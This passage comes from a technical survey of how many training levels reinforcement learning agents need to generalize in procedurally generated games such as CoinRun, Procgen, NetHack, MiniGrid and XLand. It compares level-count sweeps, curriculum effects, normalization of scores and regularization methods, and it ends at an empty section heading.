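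None of these experiments changes one feature of RandomMazes at a time, so how much each factor contributes is unclear. The evidence that routes are specific to each maze seems the strongest, because changing only the training goal and the memory that went with it nearly removed the gap.

### Fixed training time

All agents within a sweep trained for the same number of timesteps, so those with more levels practiced each one less. With the largest fixed sets in the two companion games, agents may have visited each level only a few times. An episode in RandomMazes lasts at most 500 timesteps, so the minimum is about two visits per maze for the set of 256,000 mazes. For CoinRun-Platforms, the minimum is about five visits per level for the set of 409,600 levels. Training with so few visits is not far from training on an unbounded set of levels.

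CoinRun agents trained on more levels repeat each one less often, but this probably explains little of the shrinking generalization gap. When Cobbe and colleagues trained IMPALA-CNN agents on 500 levels for 512M timesteps, overfitting began to lower the test score at around 200M, and they judged that stopping there would have raised the final score only slightly. Increasing the number of levels from 500 to 4,000 raised the test score by more than 15 points.

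Training for a fixed number of timesteps can also make a large level set look worse than it is. *Stack more levels* (2026), a study of Mario-playing agents, suggests this as one reason an agent rewarded for killing enemies won fewer new levels after training on 50,000 levels than on 10,000. In the CoinRun tables, by contrast, test scores rise with each increase in the number of training levels.

Training time matters most for CoinRun-Platforms, whose agents were still improving when the researchers stopped training them. The scores of agents trained on an unbounded level set levelled off at about 20 points after roughly 6B timesteps, three times as long as the training in the sweep. With that much training, agents with fixed sets might have memorized their levels, and the gap at 6,400 levels might have reopened.

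The CoinRun-Platforms figure of 6,400 levels holds only for agents trained for 2B timesteps. The number needed at convergence could be higher, because the gap may grow with longer training. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports a gap in the Procgen game StarPilot of −0.23 points after 8M timesteps, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 2.11 points after 25M. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game and made fewer updates to the network, so the extra timesteps may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

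## Level-count sweeps across the sixteen Procgen games

Agents needed such different numbers of levels in CoinRun, CoinRun-Platforms and RandomMazes that these three games can't establish a general pattern. In the Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues ran the same kind of sweep in sixteen games. Agents overfit strongly to small training sets in almost all of them, and closing the generalization gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many of the games, the score on the training levels also rose as the training set grew past a certain size, which is the reverse of what usually happens in supervised learning.

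### The games and the experiment

The table lists the trivial and best scores that define normalized return in hard mode.

| Game | What the player does | Trivial score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin | 5 | 10 |
| StarPilot | Shoots enemies and dodges their fire | 1.5 | 35 |
| CaveFlyer | Steers a ship through caves to a friendly ship | 2 | 13.4 |
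| Dodgeball | Hits enemies with balls, then reaches a platform | 1.5 | 19 |
| FruitBot | Steers through gaps in walls and collects only fruit | −0.5 | 27.2 |
| Chaser | Collects orbs in a maze and avoids enemies | 0.5 | 14.2 |
| Miner | Digs for diamonds among falling boulders, then exits | 1.5 | 20 |
| Jumper | Finds a carrot in an open world of platforms | 1 | 10 |
| Leaper | Crosses a road and a river | 1.5 | 10 |
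| Maze | Finds a piece of cheese | 4 | 10 |
| BigFish | Eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones | 0 | 40 |
| Heist | Collects keys to reach a locked-up gem | 2 | 10 |
| Climber | Climbs platforms and collects stars | 1 | 12.6 |
| Plunder | Sinks enemy ships and spares friendly ones | 3 | 30 |
| Ninja | Jumps across ledges, past bombs, to a mushroom | 2 | 10 |
| BossFight | Dodges and shoots one large enemy ship | 0.5 | 13 |

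For each game, Cobbe and colleagues built several training sets of 100 to 100,000 hard-mode levels and trained agents on each set with PPO for 200M timesteps. They repeated every condition four times and tested the agents zero-shot on the full distribution of levels. The agents used IMPALA-CNN without memory and saw only the current frame. All sixteen games have the same image size and the same 15 actions, so one training setup works for every game.

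One such run takes about 24 hours on a GPU. Adding one level count to the sweep, with four runs in each of the sixteen games, therefore takes roughly 1,500 GPU-hours. The researchers considered the sweep too computationally demanding to run regularly and recommended fixed training sets for routine comparisons, with 500 levels on the hard setting or 200 on the easy one.

Procgen's version of CoinRun no longer displays the character's velocity in the image. This makes it harder than the version used in the earlier sweep, so the two curves aren't comparable.

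Training performance can differ considerably between Procgen's CoinRun and the original game. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents with the IMPALA image encoder on Procgen's version for 100M timesteps. The agents averaged 9.7 points out of 10 on their training levels with 100 levels, 8.0 with 1,000 and 7.5 with 10,000. In the original game, IMPALA-CNN agents finished about 98% of their training levels with both 1,000 and 8,000 levels. Those agents trained for longer, 256M timesteps, so the velocity information missing from Procgen's version is only one possible reason for the difference.

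### How many levels the games needed

According to OpenAI's announcement of Procgen, agents need 500 to 1,000 training levels in every game before they can generalize to new levels at all. To close the generalization gap, they needed as many as 10,000 "in some cases".

BossFight doesn't fit that second statement well. Cobbe and colleagues published the sweep only as plots, but the scale of the BossFight plot runs from about 8 to 12 points. Even agents trained on 100 levels must have scored at least about 8 on new levels, or 0.6 in normalized return. The gap can't have exceeded about 4 points, or a third of the useful range. This is probably because BossFight levels resemble one another more than levels of other games do. Each is a duel with one ship, and the levels differ mainly in the ship's health, the number of rounds, the order of the ship's attacks and the meteors the player can hide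 behind.

Maze can be compared with RandomMazes because both games generate mazes of the same sizes with the same algorithm. In RandomMazes, the gap fell below one point only at 64,000 levels. If 10,000 levels were enough to close the gap in all sixteen Procgen games, Maze needed less than a sixth as many levels as RandomMazes. The main difference is that a Procgen agent sees the whole maze and has no memory, whereas a RandomMazes agent sees only part of it and has an LSTM. This supports the idea that having to remember a maze makes generalization harder. The comparison is imprecise, though, because Cobbe and colleagues gave no numerical threshold for a closed gap in Procgen.

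### The shapes of the curves

The training score can fall as the number of levels grows. In Procgen's CoinRun, this happened to Mandi and colleagues' PPO agents at least up to 10,000 levels, with scores dropping from 9.7 to 8.0 and then to 7.5. Mandi and colleagues trained only one agent per level count, so the second, smaller drop may be noise, but the first is probably real.

In other games the training score falls and then rises again as the number of training levels grows. The best published numbers come from CoinRun-Platforms, where Cobbe and colleagues measured training scores of 14.04 with 100 levels, 10.36 with 1,600 and 15.15 with 409,600. Both the fall and the rise are several times larger than the variation between repeats. The researchers also reported a rise beyond some threshold in "many" Procgen games, but they didn't list the games or the thresholds.

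CaveFlyer and Plunder are the clearest cases in which the gap is small only because agents play poorly on all levels. Judging by the plot scales, agents trained on 500 levels score below about 5 points in CaveFlyer and below about 8 in Plunder, on both training and test levels. These scores correspond to normalized returns below 0.27 and 0.19, respectively.

Both games did better elsewhere in the sweep, which runs from 100 to 100,000 levels, with a score reaching about 10 in CaveFlyer and about 20 in Plunder. Heist has a similar pattern, with scores below about 6 at 500 levels and a peak near 10 elsewhere. In these games, a training set of a few hundred levels seems too large to memorize within 200M timesteps and too small to teach general skills. The scales don't show whether the peaks came from smaller sets, larger sets or both, so sorting all sixteen games by shape would require the underlying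 scores. But the result files that Cobbe and colleagues released with their code cover only training on the full distribution and on the recommended 500 and 200 levels.

The effect of adding training levels depends on the agent as well as the game. Mandi and colleagues also trained an agent with RL², a method in which the agent plays the same level several times in a row and uses an LSTM to improve between attempts. Its training score in CoinRun rose from 4.7 with 100 levels to 7.7 with 1,000 and 7.8 with 10,000, whereas PPO's fell.

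### Why a larger training set can raise the training score

In supervised learning, each example comes with its correct answer, so adding examples doesn't help the network find the answers to the earlier ones. A reinforcement learning agent has to find good actions by trying them. If it never reaches the goal of a training level, it may never get a reward there to learn from. Practice on other levels can help it reach that goal for the first time.

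The training score is the sum of the test score and the gap, which explains part of the curve. In CoinRun-Platforms, going from 100 to 1,600 levels raised the test score by 6.7 points but shrank the gap by 10.4, so the training score fell by 3.7. The gap was then only 1.45 points, so when the test score rose another 6.3 points by 409,600 levels, the training score had to rise too. This does not explain why agents kept getting better at the game in general after they had almost stopped overfitting.

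Cobbe and colleagues attribute it to an implicit curriculum, where a curriculum is a sequence of tasks ordered from easy to hard. The game draws levels uniformly from the training set, but an agent succeeds on easy levels first, and what it learns there may help it with harder ones. Some levels are far easier than others even in CoinRun-Platforms, which has no difficulty setting.

Procgen's trivial scores, which come from a policy that can't see the game, show that many levels are easy. This policy scores about 5 in hard-mode CoinRun, where a coin is worth 10 points, so it reaches the coin in about half of all levels. It finds the cheese in about 40% of Maze levels and reaches the mushroom in about 20% of Ninja levels. An agent that has learned almost nothing therefore gets some reward to learn from.

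This account doesn't explain why the number of levels matters, because a random sample of 100 levels contains about the same share of easy ones as a sample of 100,000. The most plausible explanation is that the number of levels changes what the agent learns from the easy ones. With 100 levels, it can memorize a route through each easy level, which doesn't help on the hard ones, but with 100,000 it meets each level only a handful of times, so it mostly has to learn skills that work on many levels, such as timing a jump. Those skills also work on the hard levels in the training set. Cobbe and colleagues similarly write that a larger set helps if the agent learns to generalize between its own training levels.

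### Training on one hard level

Cobbe and colleagues also trained PPO on a single level in each of eight games (CoinRun, CaveFlyer, Leaper, Jumper, Maze, Heist, Climber and Ninja). They hand-picked levels on which a random player would almost never earn any reward. After 200M timesteps, the mean return was 0 in all eight games.

PPO fails here because it learns by comparing outcomes. If every episode returns zero, no action looks better than any other, so PPO has no signal for improving the policy.

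More attempts at a level don't help much if a random player almost never finishes it. Suppose a random player finishes once in ten million attempts, and an attempt lasts 1,000 timesteps. Training on this level alone for 200M timesteps allows 200,000 attempts, so the chance of finishing even once is about 2%. If skills learned on other levels raised the chance per attempt to one in a hundred, the agent would need about a hundred attempts on average. In a set of 1,000 equally frequent levels, it would still get about 200 attempts at this one.

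The single-level runs fit this explanation. PPO can manage the same games when it trains on many levels, and the researchers concluded that more varied levels can make exploration less of an obstacle. However, the runs are weaker evidence for the rise in the sweep. Going from one level to many adds both easy levels and variety, whereas a set of 1,600 levels already contains many easy ones. The single levels were also chosen for being exceptionally hard, and Cobbe and colleagues didn't report whether agents trained on large sets could finish them, which would have been the most direct check.

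One experiment in *RIDE* (2020) used a task from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-world puzzles, in which the agent has to deal with obstacles in a maze. Three methods that had struggled when every episode used a new maze learned to solve the task when every episode used the same maze. One of them was IMPALA's training algorithm with no added reward for exploring. A single level is often easier to learn than a whole distribution, and is harder only when the agent has no realistic chance of earning its first reward there.

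The eight games also don't cover the whole benchmark. In most of them, nearly all the reward lies at a distant goal. In Plunder, an agent earns reward as soon as it hits an enemy ship, so even random firing earns some. If Plunder's training score does rise with larger training sets, a lack of early reward is unlikely to be the reason. Agents may instead be learning to check the target in the corner of the screen, which shows the color of the enemy ships. Checking it helps on every level, but an agent that has memorized its levels doesn't need to.

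### Changing the mix of easy and hard levels

A better test would keep the supply of levels unlimited and vary only their difficulty. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues had already run such a test in four games with adjustable difficulty (*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, 2018). Two of these, Frogs and Boulderdash, are based on the same original games as Procgen's Leaper and Miner.

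The agents got a new level in every episode. In one condition, all levels had the maximum difficulty of 1. In the other, difficulty started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. The researchers trained the agents with A2C, an older algorithm related to PPO, and tested them on 30 new levels at maximum difficulty.

| Game | Timesteps | Trained only on the hardest levels | Trained on gradually harder levels |
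|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 40M | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Zelda | 100M | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Solarfox | 40M | 32.43 | 21.40 |
| Boulderdash | 60M | 8.32 | 4.86 |

In Frogs, an agent trained on an unlimited supply of hard levels learned nothing, while agents that started with easy levels won 57% of hard ones. This is the strongest support from any single game for the curriculum explanation, in which easy levels make learning possible when variety alone is not enough.

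The other games show its limits. In Zelda, the two kinds of training produced almost equal results. In Boulderdash, the agents stopped winning once the difficulty reached 0.2, so they never practiced on anything like the test levels. The difficulty never reached its maximum in Solarfox either, and one of the Solarfox averages comes from only three repeats and the other from one. Easy levels help when an agent would otherwise earn no reward, but an agent that can already earn some on hard levels may do better by practicing on those.

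*Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2024) tracked how agents progressed on different kinds of levels during ordinary training. Learning shifted gradually from easy kinds to hard ones, although nobody had arranged the levels in that order. When the researchers removed the easy, medium or hard kinds from training, the missing levels proved essential in some games, while in others the agents learned transferable skills from the remaining levels. This suggests that the curriculum matters in only some of the sixteen games. Adding more kinds of levels sped up the shift from easy to hard. This result comes closest to explaining the sweep, because it links a wider training set to faster progress on hard levels.

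"Curriculum" has a slightly different meaning in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), where an algorithm picks the next training level by estimating how much the agent could still learn from it. When rewards are rare, these choices produce a curriculum. In the Procgen sweep, the term refers only to the order in which the agent happens to master the levels, since nothing selects them.

Agents may also never learn to solve some of their training levels. In an experiment in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), PPO alone left 50 training levels unsolved in Ninja and 5 in Climber. When the agent also learned by imitation from stored play that represented the training levels evenly, the numbers fell to 8 and 2. The more balanced experience across levels seems to have helped, which fits the curriculum account, although imitation itself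 may have contributed.

### Levels in a fixed order

Cobbe and colleagues imitated the Atari setup by training agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Every episode began on the first level, an agent that completed a level moved on to the next, and the episode ended at the agent's first failure. They used easy mode to make the task more manageable and again trained for 200M timesteps with four repeats.

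The agents could in principle have gone on forever, but Cobbe and colleagues report that they rarely got past the 20th level in any game. The scales of the plots suggest that how far they got varied widely between games. Dividing the highest training scores by the best score for one level gives roughly 3 levels in Heist, 8 in Leaper and 18 in Maze. CoinRun's scale extends to 1,200 points, which at 10 points per coin would be more than 100 levels. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description.

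When levels come in a fixed order, the agent sees level 8 only after completing the first seven, and one very hard level can keep it from ever reaching the rest. In the sweep, an agent that fails on a hard level gets a different level in the next episode. The fixed order therefore removes most of the levels and most of the implicit curriculum.

Scores collapsed in most games when the researchers chose the test sequences at random. The agents did perform worse, but the scoring exaggerates how much. If an agent completes each new level with probability p, and the episode ends at the first failure, it completes p/(1 − p) levels on average. An agent that completes half of new levels would average only one level per episode. If it completed 20 levels per episode in training, its score would fall by about 95%.

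The same agent would have a gap of about 50 percentage points under the ordinary one-level test. That is still larger than the gap of about 33 points in the original CoinRun with 100 training levels, as you would expect from an agent that has practiced on 20 or fewer. The experiment is good evidence that a high score on a fixed sequence is a poor measure of skill on new levels. It can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of having so few levels, because Cobbe and colleagues didn't train agents on the same levels in random order.

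## Level-count sweeps with other agents and in other games

Most of the sweeps so far trained PPO agents in games that OpenAI designed. The gap also shrinks with more levels for a planning agent in Procgen, and for agents in NetHack and in MiniGrid's small puzzles, so the pattern isn't limited to PPO or to OpenAI's games. The number of levels needed to make the gap small varies widely, partly because the studies don't all count the same thing as a level.

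### A planning agent on Procgen

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) used the Procgen games with a different agent, MuZero. MuZero learns a model of the game and uses it to look ahead. The model predicts the coming rewards, the return the agent can expect afterwards, and the actions a search would favor, but not the next picture. Before each action, MuZero simulates 50 continuations inside this model and is more likely to choose the actions that turn out well. It also stores its past play and searches the old positions again as the model improves, so it learns more from each timestep than PPO does.

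The researchers trained agents on 10, 100 and 500 hard-mode levels and on the unbounded level set, for 30M timesteps per game. Besides plain MuZero, they tested three versions with an extra prediction task that needs no reward. In the first, the network reconstructs the picture; in the contrastive version, it distinguishes the true future frame from unrelated ones; and in the self-predictive version, it predicts its own later internal description of the game. Each cell below gives the training score and then the test score, as normalized returns averaged over the sixteen games.

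| Training levels | Plain MuZero | With reconstruction | With contrastive task | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 / 0.07 | 0.76 / 0.12 | 0.76 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.72 / 0.29 | 0.82 / 0.47 | 0.76 / 0.46 | 0.79 / 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.72 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.64 |
| Unbounded | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.83 |

Plain MuZero's gap falls from 0.66 with 10 levels to 0.43 with 100 and 0.22 with 500. Its training score barely changes, so the reduction comes from better play on new levels. The first two rows come from one run per game. The sweep has no setting between 500 levels and an unlimited supply, so it can't show where in that range the gap closes.

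Planning did not reduce the gap. For PPO agents trained on 500 levels for 200M timesteps, Anand and colleagues list a training score of 0.41 and a test score of 0.22, a gap of 0.19. MuZero, the planning agent, has a slightly larger gap, but its test score is more than twice as high. A Q-learning agent with the same network and the same stored play as MuZero is a closer comparison. It estimates the return from each action without looking ahead. It scored 0.51 in training and 0.36 on new levels, a gap of only 0.15, but MuZero still scored higher on new levels.

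The extra prediction tasks reduced the number of levels MuZero needed for a given test score, but only once it had enough levels to learn from. With 10 training levels, they raised the test score by at most 0.06. With 100, the contrastive version scored 0.46, close to the 0.50 that plain MuZero reached with 500. Anand and colleagues also compared agents at equal training scores and found that those with an extra task generally did better on new levels, so the tasks do more than speed up learning.

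In single games, the number of levels needed can depend heavily on the agent. In Plunder, PPO agents trained on 500 levels play poorly on both training and new levels. Plain MuZero does little better, scoring 0.38 in training and 0.17 on new levels, but the contrastive version scores 0.97 and 0.94. For that agent, 500 levels are nearly enough to close Plunder's gap, so the game itself doesn't require thousands. The plain agent's trouble may be that its model loses small details. In another game, Chaser, the researchers turned the network's internal state back into pictures. Plain MuZero had kept the character's exact position only for the current frame, while the version with reconstruction could predict it several steps ahead.

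In Maze, all four versions of MuZero scored below zero on new levels. Plain MuZero scored 0.58 on its 500 training mazes and −0.25 on new ones, and the best of the other three versions scored −0.19 on new ones. Plain MuZero found the cheese in about 75% of the training mazes but only 25% of the new ones, which is worse than the roughly 40% for a policy that can't see the game. The model MuZero uses to look ahead may have been wrong about unfamiliar mazes, but the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the low scores.

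### NetHack

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game played in a text terminal. The player must descend through more than 50 generated floors, fetch an amulet and get out again. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a testbed for learning agents. The paper's agent receives a 21 by 79 grid of symbols instead of an image, along with numbers such as the hero's health. Each symbol stands for a monster, an object or a piece of the dungeon. The agent has an LSTM and learns with IMPALA's training algorithm instead of PPO.

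Küttler and colleagues trained agents on sets of seeds of different sizes and tested them on 100 held-out seeds. In one task, the agent earns a reward for finding the staircase down from the first floor within 1,000 timesteps, and in the other, it tries to raise the in-game score. Small sets gave high training scores and poor test scores. The test score rose with every increase in the number of seeds, and the gap between training and test scores was narrow from 1,000 seeds on. The researchers published these results only as curves. They give a training length of 1 billion timesteps for their main experiments but don't explicitly state it for this one.

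A narrow gap is not enough to support their conclusion that 1,000 seeds make memorization infeasible. In RandomMazes, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those but only 68% of new ones, so an agent with an LSTM can overfit to a set of that size. With only 100 test seeds, the standard error is also about 4 percentage points at a success rate of around 75%, which is typical of the staircase task with most characters, so a gap of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

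There are reasons to expect NetHack agents to need fewer levels than Procgen agents, even though NetHack is a far more complicated game. A given monster has the same symbol in every NetHack dungeon, whereas Procgen changes the artwork and backgrounds from level to level, and a network can learn to rely on them. The NetHack agent also gets a separate close-up of the 9 by 9 cells around the hero, which the researchers added to improve generalization. Finally, the agents meet little of the game's complexity. In the main experiments, where every episode had a new seed, the most successful character averaged 748 points, while players who finish the game score from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions. The figure of 1,000 seeds applies to agents learning to survive the first few floors, and an agent good enough to go deeper might need many more.

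### MiniGrid

*Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* reports a level-count sweep on four MiniGrid tasks. In two, the agent has to find a key and reach a ball behind a locked door. In the other two, it has to pass through a series of up to 12 rooms to reach a green square. It sees only a 7 by 7 patch of cells, as a list of what each cell contains. It scores between 0.1 and 1 point for finishing a level, depending on speed, and nothing for failing to finish.

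The agents learned by imitating their own best episodes and earned a bonus for exploring. After 10M to 20M timesteps, agents trained on 1,000 levels did about as well on new levels as on their training levels. These results are also reported only as curves.

The same study puts the requirement for Procgen at over 10,000 levels, but its Procgen curves, for Ninja and Climber, are reproduced from Cobbe and colleagues rather than newly measured. The phrase "requires training over 10,000 levels" may also mean training across 10,000 levels, which would match OpenAI's own figure. Either way, the tenfold difference between the two benchmarks can't be attributed to the games alone, because the Procgen agents used another algorithm and trained at least ten times as long, which gave them more opportunity to memorize.

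The study attributes the difference to the greater variability of Procgen's levels, and this is probably right, because a patch of 49 cells with a few kinds of object can't vary as much as a color picture. But a restricted view doesn't explain everything, since RandomMazes agents also see only a small patch and need 64,000 levels. The rooms in MiniGrid follow one another, so looking for the next door is a good plan in every level, whereas the route through a maze differs from level to level.

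### XLand, where a level has two parts

The largest counts come from XLand, DeepMind's generator of three-dimensional tasks. An XLand task combines a world, meaning the terrain and the objects in it, with a game, meaning a goal and a set of rules about what happens when objects touch. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent called AdA on two pools of tasks:

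| Pool | Worlds | Games | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200M |
| Large | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25B |

AdA plays each task several times in a row and can use what it learned in earlier attempts because its Transformer network keeps a memory of them. The researchers trained Transformers with 23M and 75M parameters on each pool for 25B timesteps, then tested them on 1,000 held-out tasks with varying numbers of attempts. A test with a single attempt is zero-shot.

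Both networks scored higher on the test tasks after training on the large pool, and the larger network gained more. The improvement was most visible at the 20th percentile of test tasks, so the large pool mainly helped on tasks where the agent was weak. Bauer and colleagues suggest that large networks are especially prone to overfitting to a small pool. This is plausible, but they report no training scores for this comparison, so readers can't compute a generalization gap. Each condition also had only one run. All four agents spent their first 4B timesteps partly imitating the same teacher, which had trained on the small pool, and this may have reduced the measured difference between the two pools.

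The agent can't have practiced on more than a small part of the 200M tasks, which makes it seem less odd that 200M could be too few. The training procedure selected tasks during training and ran 30 episodes of each one. Covering all 200M in 25B timesteps would have allowed only about four timesteps per episode, and a single attempt can last 300. If episodes typically contained three or four full-length attempts, the agent trained on fewer than a million tasks, whichever pool they came from.

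So the small pool was probably limited by its number of distinct worlds and games, not its number of tasks. Each world appears in 50,000 tasks and each game in 4,000, so the agent met the same ones repeatedly. By the estimate above, it would have visited each world in roughly 200 different tasks, compared with 16 in the large pool. Counting combinations makes a training set sound far more varied than it is. A designer could give each of 500 Procgen layouts ten backgrounds and count them as 5,000 levels, but an agent would still have only 500 layouts to learn from.

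### Comparing the level counts

| Game | Agent | What counts as one level | Timesteps | Levels for a small gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | PPO, IMPALA-CNN | An obstacle course | 256M | 4,000 |
| RandomMazes | PPO, IMPALA-CNN with LSTM | A maze | 256M | 64,000 |
| Procgen | PPO, IMPALA-CNN | A level of one game | 200M | Up to 10,000 |
| Procgen | MuZero | A level of one game | 30M | More than 500 on average |
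| NetHack | IMPALA's algorithm with LSTM | A whole dungeon | Not reported | About 1,000 |
| MiniGrid | Self-imitation with exploration bonus | A grid layout | 10M–20M | About 1,000 |
| XLand | AdA | A world with a game | 25B | Not measured |

Some of the spread in the last column comes from different definitions of a "small" gap. The CoinRun figure is for a gap below 2 percentage points, but the NetHack and MiniGrid figures come from descriptions of curves. In CoinRun, a threshold of 20 points would lower the requirement from 4,000 levels to 500, so the difference between 1,000 levels in NetHack and 4,000 in CoinRun may come only from the definitions. The difference between 1,000 in MiniGrid and 64,000 in RandomMazes is too large to explain this way, and is most likely due to the games themselves.

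A NetHack seed can also provide more training levels than a Procgen seed. In the staircase task the agent plays only one floor per seed, but in the score task it may play several floors of the same dungeon. When every episode had a new seed, the most successful character reached the fifth floor on average. A thousand seeds could therefore provide several thousand floors, which is closer to the level counts in Procgen.

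Differences in training length are harder to correct for. One remedy is to train every agent to the same training score. Outside games, *ProcTHOR* (2022), which generates simulated houses for household robots, trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 houses until each succeeded 80% of the time in training. In AI2-iTHOR, a separate collection of simulated rooms, the agents then succeeded 28.7%, 42.0%, 53.0% and 64.9% of the time. Every tenfold increase in houses added 11 to 13 points despite equal training success, so the benefit of variety doesn't depend on the agents with more houses having learned less about each. The test rooms didn't come from the generator, so the 15-point difference between training and test success with 10,000 houses isn't strictly a generalization gap. Results on two of the other three test sets were less regular.

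### Pretrained models

The game-playing agents in these sweeps learned to see and act from the games alone, except that AdA had early help from a teacher. A model pretrained on large collections of text and images might need fewer levels, since it can already recognize a ladder or a key. I found no published sweep that tests this. Testing it would require training a pretrained model on generated games with different numbers of levels and reporting both training and test scores.

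The closest studies each cover only part of the question. The *ProcTHOR* agents used an image network pretrained on pictures and captions, but they moved through houses and played no games. *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments* (Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested pretrained models on Procgen, including GPT-4.1 and OpenVLA, a model built to control robots, and all of them had serious difficulty. These models are now old. They were also tested zero-shot on unfamiliar games, so the result doesn't show how many levels such a model would need if it could practice.

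*RLVE* (2025) trained language models by reinforcement learning on generated problems and found that adding training environments improved performance on environments not used in training. Each environment is a family of problems with its own generator. It therefore corresponds to a game rather than a level, and the finding concerns the number of training games.

Results with other agents give some reason to expect that pretraining would reduce the number of levels an agent needs, but not at very small level counts. MuZero's extra prediction tasks improved its representation of what was on the screen, which helped a lot with 100 levels and hardly at all with 10. Pretraining might have a similar effect. But pretrained models are large, and AdA's larger network gained more from the larger pool than its smaller one did. A direct test would train a pretrained model and a randomly initialized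 copy of the same network on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels of one game, and compare how many levels each needs to reach a given test score.

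## Benchmarks that fix the level count at 200 or 500

Most Procgen studies compare methods at a single level count, usually the 200 or 500 that Cobbe and colleagues recommended. This takes much less compute than a full sweep of level counts, but it gives only one point on each method's curve. Interpreting that point also requires knowing how the researchers trained and scored the agent.

### The two protocols

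| | Easy mode | Hard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 200 | 500 |
| Timesteps | 25M | 200M |
| Timesteps per training level | 125,000 | 400,000 |
| GPU time for one run | About 3 hours | About 24 hours |
| GPU time for three runs of all sixteen games | About 144 hours | About 1,150 hours |

In both modes, agents are tested zero-shot on the full distribution of levels. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 training levels because generalization began to take effect near that number in their sweep. With far fewer levels, almost every method would do badly on new ones, while training on far more would leave little gap to close. The sweep used hard mode, so it supports the choice of 500 more directly than the choice of 200.

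The training length is less well justified. Cobbe and colleagues call 200M timesteps an arbitrary choice that follows the custom for Atari games, and their generalization protocol doesn't formally limit training. The hard protocol gives an agent over three times as much practice per level as the easy one, so the agent has more opportunity to memorize the levels.

Scores from the 200-level and 500-level protocols aren't interchangeable. With 200 easy levels, the agents in the resolution study by Trumpp and colleagues reached normalized training scores of about 0.9, so nearly all of their shortfall on new levels was due to overfitting. With 500 hard levels, the PPO agents that Anand and colleagues used for comparison scored only 0.41 in training, so most of their shortfall on new levels was already present on the training levels.

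### Normalized return

To average over the sixteen games, researchers use the normalized return, (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min). The two limits usually differ between easy and hard mode, so readers need to know the mode to interpret a normalized score. In easy-mode Miner, R_min is 1.5 and R_max is 13, so an agent that averages 5.93 points has a normalized return of (5.93 − 1.5) / (13 − 1.5), or about 0.39. In hard mode, R_max is 20, and the same 5.93 points would give a normalized return of about 0.24.

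Cobbe and colleagues set the upper limits in three ways. In eleven games, the best possible reward is easy to work out from the rules. For CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, they generated many levels and averaged the maximum reward available in each. StarPilot and FruitBot have no obvious practical maximum, so the team trained PPO agents for 8 billion timesteps, with batches eight times the usual size, and used their scores. These agents looked very close to optimal, but a score of 1 in either game means only that an agent matched the PPO agent's score, which may be below the true maximum.

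Studies also differ in how they combine scores across games. Cobbe and colleagues take the plain mean, while Trumpp and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which averages the scores after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. With sixteen games and five runs of each, this discards 40 of the 80 scores. It keeps a few extreme runs from dominating the result, but the result may hardly change when a method greatly improves an agent's scores in two or three of its worst games.

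### Regularization in CoinRun with 500 levels

Researchers tested methods on 500 levels before Procgen. In the CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues followed their sweep with experiments at 500 levels on regularization, techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. These were routine in supervised learning but rare in reinforcement learning. IMPALA-CNN's gap of about 19 points at 500 levels left plenty of room for improvement.

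The researchers first tried L2 regularization, which penalizes large network weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training. Both noticeably reduced the gap, though dropout had a smaller effect. The best L2 coefficient was 0.0001 and the best dropout probability was 0.1. Dropout slowed learning, so agents using it trained for 512M timesteps instead of 256M.

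Data augmentation alters the pictures without changing the game. The researchers covered several rectangles of each picture with random colors so that the agent couldn't depend on any one patch of the screen. They also added batch normalization, which rescales each layer's output using statistics from the current batch of data, after every convolutional layer. Each method raised the test score. Combining them with the L2 penalty did only slightly better than the best of the three alone, and the researchers suspected that all three addressed much the same cause of overfitting.

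Two ways of adding randomness to the agent's behavior each improved generalization more than any of the other techniques, and by similar amounts. One sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. The other increased PPO's entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability over several actions. Randomness probably helps because a memorized route stops working once a random action moves the character off it. The agent then has to learn what to do from many nearby positions, so it gets more varied experience from the same 500 levels.

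Zhang and colleagues found that random starts and randomly repeated actions often failed to prevent memorization in their mazes. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit of randomness to vary a lot between games and to be smaller in games that are already unpredictable. They also had little success combining randomness with the other techniques, and couldn't say why.

In the sweep, going from 500 to 1,000 levels raised IMPALA-CNN's test score by about 4.6 points, so a technique that adds that much at 500 levels helps as much as doubling the training set. Exact conversions are impossible because Cobbe and colleagues published the regularization results only as plots. They also used the same 500 levels for every run, so the variation between runs doesn't include the effect of which levels were chosen. That effect is probably small, since the test score at 500 levels had a standard deviation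 of only about one point in the sweep, where every repeat used a fresh set of levels.

### The NeurIPS 2020 competition

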